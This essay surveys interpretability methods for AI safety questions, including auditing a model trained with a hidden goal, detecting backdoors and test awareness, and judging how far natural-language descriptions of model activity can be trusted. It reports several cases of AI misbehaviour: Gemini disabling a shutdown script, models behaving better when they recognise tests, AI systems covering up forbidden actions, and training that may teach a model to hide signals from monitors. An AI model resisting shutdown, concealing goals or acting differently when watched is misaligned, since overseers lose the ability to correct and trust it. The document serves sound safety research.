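The researchers traced the drop in accuracy to attention. Features that detect harm interact with refusal features to reduce how much information certain attention heads take from the correct option. When the researchers turned down a single refusal feature, accuracy rose to 93%.

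The model scored 48.1%, which is about what guessing would give. If it had known every answer and always withheld it, it would have scored close to 0%. The score is consistent with the model having trouble picking out the right option, but it might instead have withheld the answer to half of the questions and answered the rest normally.

The explanation names one feature and its main effect, and omits nearly everything else in the model. That was enough to repair about 58 of the 67 wrong answers. The rest may have persisted because there is another route, or because the researchers' change was too crude. To stop a behaviour completely, an engineer needs a blocking set, not just the smallest circuit that produces it. The engineer also has to check what else depends on the feature, since turning down a refusal feature might make the model more willing to answer dangerous requests.

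Sometimes the best thing to change is outside the network. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally replied in Russian to an English message. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues investigated why with their method, which translates a model's activity into English descriptions. The descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker from early on. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the message's mention of vodka to champagne.

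They found the same pattern in conversations where the model switched to Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish, so they suspected the training data. It contained prompts translated into English but paired with answers still in the original language. A minimal circuit for replying in Russian would have identified the components involved but not the faulty data.

An even simpler method worked for Google DeepMind's team. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and told it that it would be shut down before it had finished. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script. After reading its written reasoning, the team hypothesised that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they added a sentence saying that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. But when another group, Palisade, tried this on some of OpenAI's Codex models, a few still resisted occasionally. The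 explanation was therefore adequate for Gemini in that setting, but not for all the Codex models.

### Does the model have a hidden goal?

A hidden goal could affect any conversation, and an auditor looking for one doesn't know which behaviour to explain. But circuit searches start from a chosen behaviour, so the auditor must first have one they suspect.

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model for auditors to practise on. They first trained it on documents about an invented academic paper, which listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. For example, reward models supposedly gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and hide the reason.

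Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the hidden goal. The fourth team could only send messages to the model and did not find the goal, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier* (March 2025). A later comparison of eight techniques found that searching the training data and examining autoencoder features worked best.

A real hidden goal would probably be harder to find. The practice model was trained on documents that stated the cause of its behaviour, and a search of the training data could find them. In a real model, the cause might be spread thinly over millions of examples.

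Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed this advantage in 2026. They gave an AI auditor different sets of tools for examining a version of the same practice model. Auditors that could read descriptions of the model's activity found the root cause even when they couldn't see the training data. Features from a sparse autoencoder trained on general text did not reliably help. The auditors could find a feature for chocolate in recipes, but not one for the idea that connected this preference with the others.

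So the finer detail was less useful here. A list of 47 odd preferences doesn't reveal a goal until somebody sees what they have in common. The descriptions helped auditors see this, but didn't help them find more of the preferences.

The result depended on which layer the researchers examined. Descriptions of a layer just before the middle of the model mentioned reward models, while those of a later layer mentioned only the separate preferences. An auditor who chose the later layer might have missed the goal. The describing model also began as a copy of the audited model, so it had already learned about the invented paper. When auditors could search only the data from the first stage of training, they found the documents almost immediately, and the descriptions added nothing.

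### When a description invents its content

The descriptions often contain false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that for Claude Opus 4.6, claims about the theme of a text were right 64% of the time, claims about a person or thing 28%, and claims about finer details 24%.

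The training can leave a false description in place as long as the activity can still be reconstructed from it. A reconstruction scores 1 if it is perfect and 0 if it is no better than always guessing the average. Before this training, the copy that writes the descriptions is trained on another model's guesses about what the model under study might be thinking.

*How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders* tests how much these guesses matter, using a model with 7 billion weights. In one experiment, every guess ended with the statement that Carthage must be destroyed. Training removed this sentence within 100 steps because it took up space without helping the reconstruction.

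Another experiment started from deliberately false guesses. After training, 99.3% of the claims in the descriptions were still implausible, yet the reconstruction score was 0.68, almost as good as the 0.70 for descriptions trained on honest guesses. Even with honest guesses, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during training.

This may be because most of the useful information is in the last paragraph of each description, which concerns the latest word in the text. Descriptions trained on that paragraph alone scored 0.67. Whatever the reason, an auditor can't take a good reconstruction as evidence that the description is true. The size of the problem may differ in larger models, since the experiment used a small model and little data, and Anthropic's descriptions of Opus 4.6 are much more accurate.

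Anyone can check claims about the text by reading it, but claims about what the model was thinking need other evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust a claim more if it concerns a general theme or recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring words, because both kinds were true more often in the cases they could check. They use the descriptions to generate hypotheses, which they test by other means.

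### A wrong tool and a right answer

One of their cases shows how such a hypothesis can become an explanation worth accepting. A user gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and asked it to use a tool that runs code. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model told the user that the answer was 491 and didn't mention the tool's different result. It had been told that users couldn't see the tool's output but that it should report results accurately.

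The full question might look like this:

- **User:** an auditor who has to decide whether the model is safe to release.
- **Contrast:** why did it report 491 instead of 492?
- **Scope:** this one conversation.
- **Tolerated error:** the explanation may get small details wrong, but it must not mistake a plan to deceive for something harmless, or the reverse.
- **Action:** if the model planned to deceive the user, the auditor has to look for deception elsewhere. If it simply trusted its own arithmetic, developers can train it to mention such conflicts.

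At least three explanations are possible. The model may have overlooked the tool's result, planned to mislead the user, or worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that.

The descriptions best supported the last one. They suggested that the model had calculated 491 before it called the tool. They mentioned deception only at the point where the model wrote its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had noticed the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive.

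Because a description like this could be entirely made up, they used a second method to estimate how much each internal feature contributed to the answer. Features for "ends with 91" were already active while the model was reading the sum. When it wrote the answer, it drew on both its own result and the tool's, but more on its own. This is evidence that the model had not overlooked the tool.

An auditor could reasonably accept that the model's own calculation outweighed the tool's result in this conversation. A stricter auditor could patch in the early activity from a sum that ends in 37 and see whether the reported answer changes. The auditor could also test sums that are too hard for the model to calculate without the tool. If the explanation is right, the model should report whatever the tool returns for those sums.

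The smallest circuit that outputs 491 could have left out part of the explanation. The route from the tool's result favored 492 but was outweighed by the route to 491, so a circuit can reproduce the answer without it. The auditor has to know about both routes, though, because the question was why the model said 491 instead of 492.

The explanation doesn't show that Opus 4.6 never deceives anyone, which is a broader claim, or even why it kept quiet about the conflict here, which is a question with a different contrast.

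### How will it behave in new conditions?

Testers want to know what a model will do after release, but they can only observe it in tests. The tests are therefore a proxy task, a measurable stand-in for the real goal. If the model recognises the tests and behaves better in them, the results no longer show how it will behave after release.

In the best-known case, researchers weakened Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests, and its rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to roughly 8%. They weakened it by steering, which adds or subtracts one direction in the model's activity. They didn't need to identify a circuit, and sparse autoencoders did no better than this simpler method.

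The 8% could be a side effect of steering, since the direction the researchers subtracted might have contained something related to misalignment as well as recognition of tests. Nanda and colleagues doubt that this happened but consider it important to check. One could check by making the tests more realistic without steering the model. If misbehaviour also rises then, a side effect is a less likely explanation.

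Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made a similar comparison for Opus 4.6, but measured whether the model recognised a test rather than how badly it behaved. They described the activity at 50 random points in each response and counted the response as aware if the model's suspicion of a test appeared in any description. This happened in two of 50 ordinary coding conversations, both about designing tests. The rate was above 5% in 10 of 16 sets of test conversations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never wrote that it suspected a test.

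The measure also responded as expected when the conditions changed. Steering towards recognition raised it, and steering away lowered it. Rewriting the tests to sound more like real requests lowered it or left it the same in all 11 sets tried.

But the measure missed some of the awareness in a test about blackmail, where the model said it suspected a test more often than that suspicion appeared in the descriptions. The responses were thousands of words long. If only 1% of the points in a response reveal the suspicion, a random sample of 50 points will miss all of them about 60% of the time. The researchers therefore use the measure to compare tests, and don't treat a rate of 20% as the model's own estimate of the odds that it is being tested.

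Predicting behaviour in new conditions takes more detail than raising an alarm. A developer has to know what the model's good behaviour depends on and whether that will still be present after release. Knowing that the model behaves well, or even which direction in its activity represents "this is a test", is not enough. A minimal circuit found on test prompts could easily mislead the developer, because it can leave out any part that matters only on other prompts.

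### Is a dangerous behaviour absent?

Interpretability is better at finding a problem than at ruling one out. Nanda is optimistic about using it to demonstrate misalignment, but adds that "failure to do so tells us little" (quoted in Henry, 2026, *Whatever the Odds*).

How much an audit that finds nothing should lower an auditor's suspicion depends on how often the method would have found the problem. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and uses a method that finds such goals 70% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance falls to about 3%. But the 70% would have to come from tests on models in which researchers had planted goals, and the method might detect real hidden goals less often. If it finds only 20% of them, the chance falls to about 8%.

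Random tests can't rule out rare triggers, and proofs that cover every input are infeasible for large models. Descriptions in words may also miss a trigger. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that a model with a planted backdoor may be unable to describe its trigger, even where other methods can detect it.

This question requires almost the opposite of a minimal circuit, which contains only enough parts to produce a behaviour somebody has observed. Researchers haven't observed a dormant behaviour, so they have nothing to reproduce. To show that it is absent, they would have to account for every part of the network that could produce it, including parts that did nothing in any test. Circuits would be unreliable evidence in any case, because Mahale's equally defensible settings often led to different statements about GPT-2.

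Henry proposes treating interpretability as one layer of defence among several. A company that can't prove a behaviour is absent can still limit what the model can do and monitor it for signs of trouble, which replaces one question that nobody can answer with several narrower ones.

### Whether safety requires understanding the whole

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, think that narrower questions are not enough for safety, which requires understanding how the trained system functions as a whole. They argue that much work on explaining AI doesn't provide this understanding because it divides a system into separate aspects and explains each by itself. They recommend combining several strategies for discovering mechanisms, as biologists do when they work out how the parts of an organism fit together.

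The five questions support them only in part. A probe can detect a deceptive response even if nobody knows how the whole model works, and Anthropic's researchers corrected most of the wrong answers to harmful-sounding questions by changing one feature. But predicting behaviour in new conditions requires knowing how parts interact, and showing that a behaviour is absent requires knowing that no part has been overlooked.

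Even if Kästner and Crook are right about every safety question, it wouldn't follow that safety needs minimal circuits. They ask for an explanation that is wide in scope, but it can be coarse in detail. Someone can know how the heart, lungs and blood work together without knowing every cell. The smallest set of parts that keeps a person alive for an hour, by contrast, would leave out the kidneys, which the person needs to survive longer.

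A coarse understanding of a whole network might still miss a rare danger, since a backdoor could be in the details it leaves out. People accept this risk for most systems because they don't expect anyone to have hidden something there, but they can't be as sure of that with AI models.

### Measurable tasks or full understanding

Nanda and colleagues have given up on complete reverse engineering because understanding a whole model is difficult. They want researchers to choose a real safety goal, find a proxy task for it, and judge their methods by the results. A proxy task is good if success on it would convince the researchers that they had made progress towards the goal.

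They came to this view partly through their own work on sparse autoencoders. For much of 2024 they tried to make the autoencoders' reconstructions more accurate, but they couldn't say how accurate the reconstructions needed to be, or what a small improvement would be useful for. They learned more from trying to use autoencoders for specific tasks. The features often worked less well than simpler methods when researchers already knew what to look for, but they helped researchers discover things they hadn't thought of.

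Their standard allows understanding for its own sake, because a proxy task can be as simple as a prediction that could turn out wrong. But a proxy task can also fail to measure the real goal. They give the example of a lie detector that only notices explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a test full of such admissions but miss a careful liar, so researchers have to keep asking how a method could succeed at the task without achieving the goal.

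Some readers objected that this attitude discourages important science. One commenter pointed out that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted what their theories would be good for, let alone planned to finish within ten years, and complained that much of the safety field no longer tries to solve the whole problem. Others replied that most progress consists of modest improvements, which could reduce the risk substantially. Nanda and colleagues accept that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but think that too many already do.

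Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, defends the goal of fully understanding a network. Gao compares partial methods to looking for a bug in a program by printing a few values at a time, which can mislead the programmer. Full understanding is like using a debugger, which lets the programmer see every step and quickly find wrong assumptions. It should also stay useful for longer, because engineers who know why a safety method works can tell which changes to future models might break it.

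Another argument in the comments was that training a model until a monitor stops raising alarms may teach it to hide the signal instead of dropping the behaviour. Developers with a deeper understanding could correct the cause and might be harder to fool.

The main evidence for Gao's optimism comes from OpenAI's work on weight-sparse models, in which training forces most of the weights to be zero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, so a researcher has fewer paths to trace. One such model has to close quoted text in a computer program with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Two neurons detect the quotation mark and whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies this information to the end of the text.

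Gao contrasts circuits like this with the one that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. That circuit's 26 heads have 64 channels each, for a total of more than 1,600. The weight-sparse models handle tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The test of their circuits was also slightly stricter, because the researchers replaced everything outside the circuit with its average over general text, not just over task examples.

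This is the best case so far for looking for very small circuits. Adolfi and colleagues had suggested that researchers look for structure that makes circuits easier to find, and weight-sparse training deliberately builds such structure into the model. But OpenAI had to train these models from scratch, and Gao concedes that the approach can't scale to the most capable models by itself. The hope is either to use it to understand a model like the first GPT and learn from that how to study larger ones, or to apply it to a small part of an existing model.

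Cammarata offers a different reason for hope. In an image model that early researchers studied, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. After ordinary design improvements, with no change in the model's size or training data, 99% to 100% of them were. If most neurons in language models are as easy to interpret, researchers could study them without first training a second model, though they would still have to work out how the neurons combine.

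A commenter on Gao's essay questions whether full understanding is possible, since a large model contains far more detail than any person can hold in mind. A weaker goal is to be able to answer any particular question, given enough time. But to be certain of an answer, a researcher would have to show that nothing else in the model makes it wrong, which again requires all the detail. If researchers settle for answers that are only more reliable than before, the commenter sees little difference between the ambitious and pragmatic approaches.

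That objection is strong against claims of certainty, but much of Gao's position survives it. The two sides would still do different research, and the commenter wants both kinds to continue. Gao also admits that every current method scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise, and sees this as a reason to keep those tests as a target.

Lindsey gives several reasons why the Anthropic team has moved towards the pragmatic side. Models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, so people can rely less on reading it. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were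 thinking at the time.

Safety questions are mostly about particular outputs and their causes, and coarse explanations have the best record on such questions. Anthropic now monitors its deployed models using methods built on tools that translate activity into text, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a main defence.
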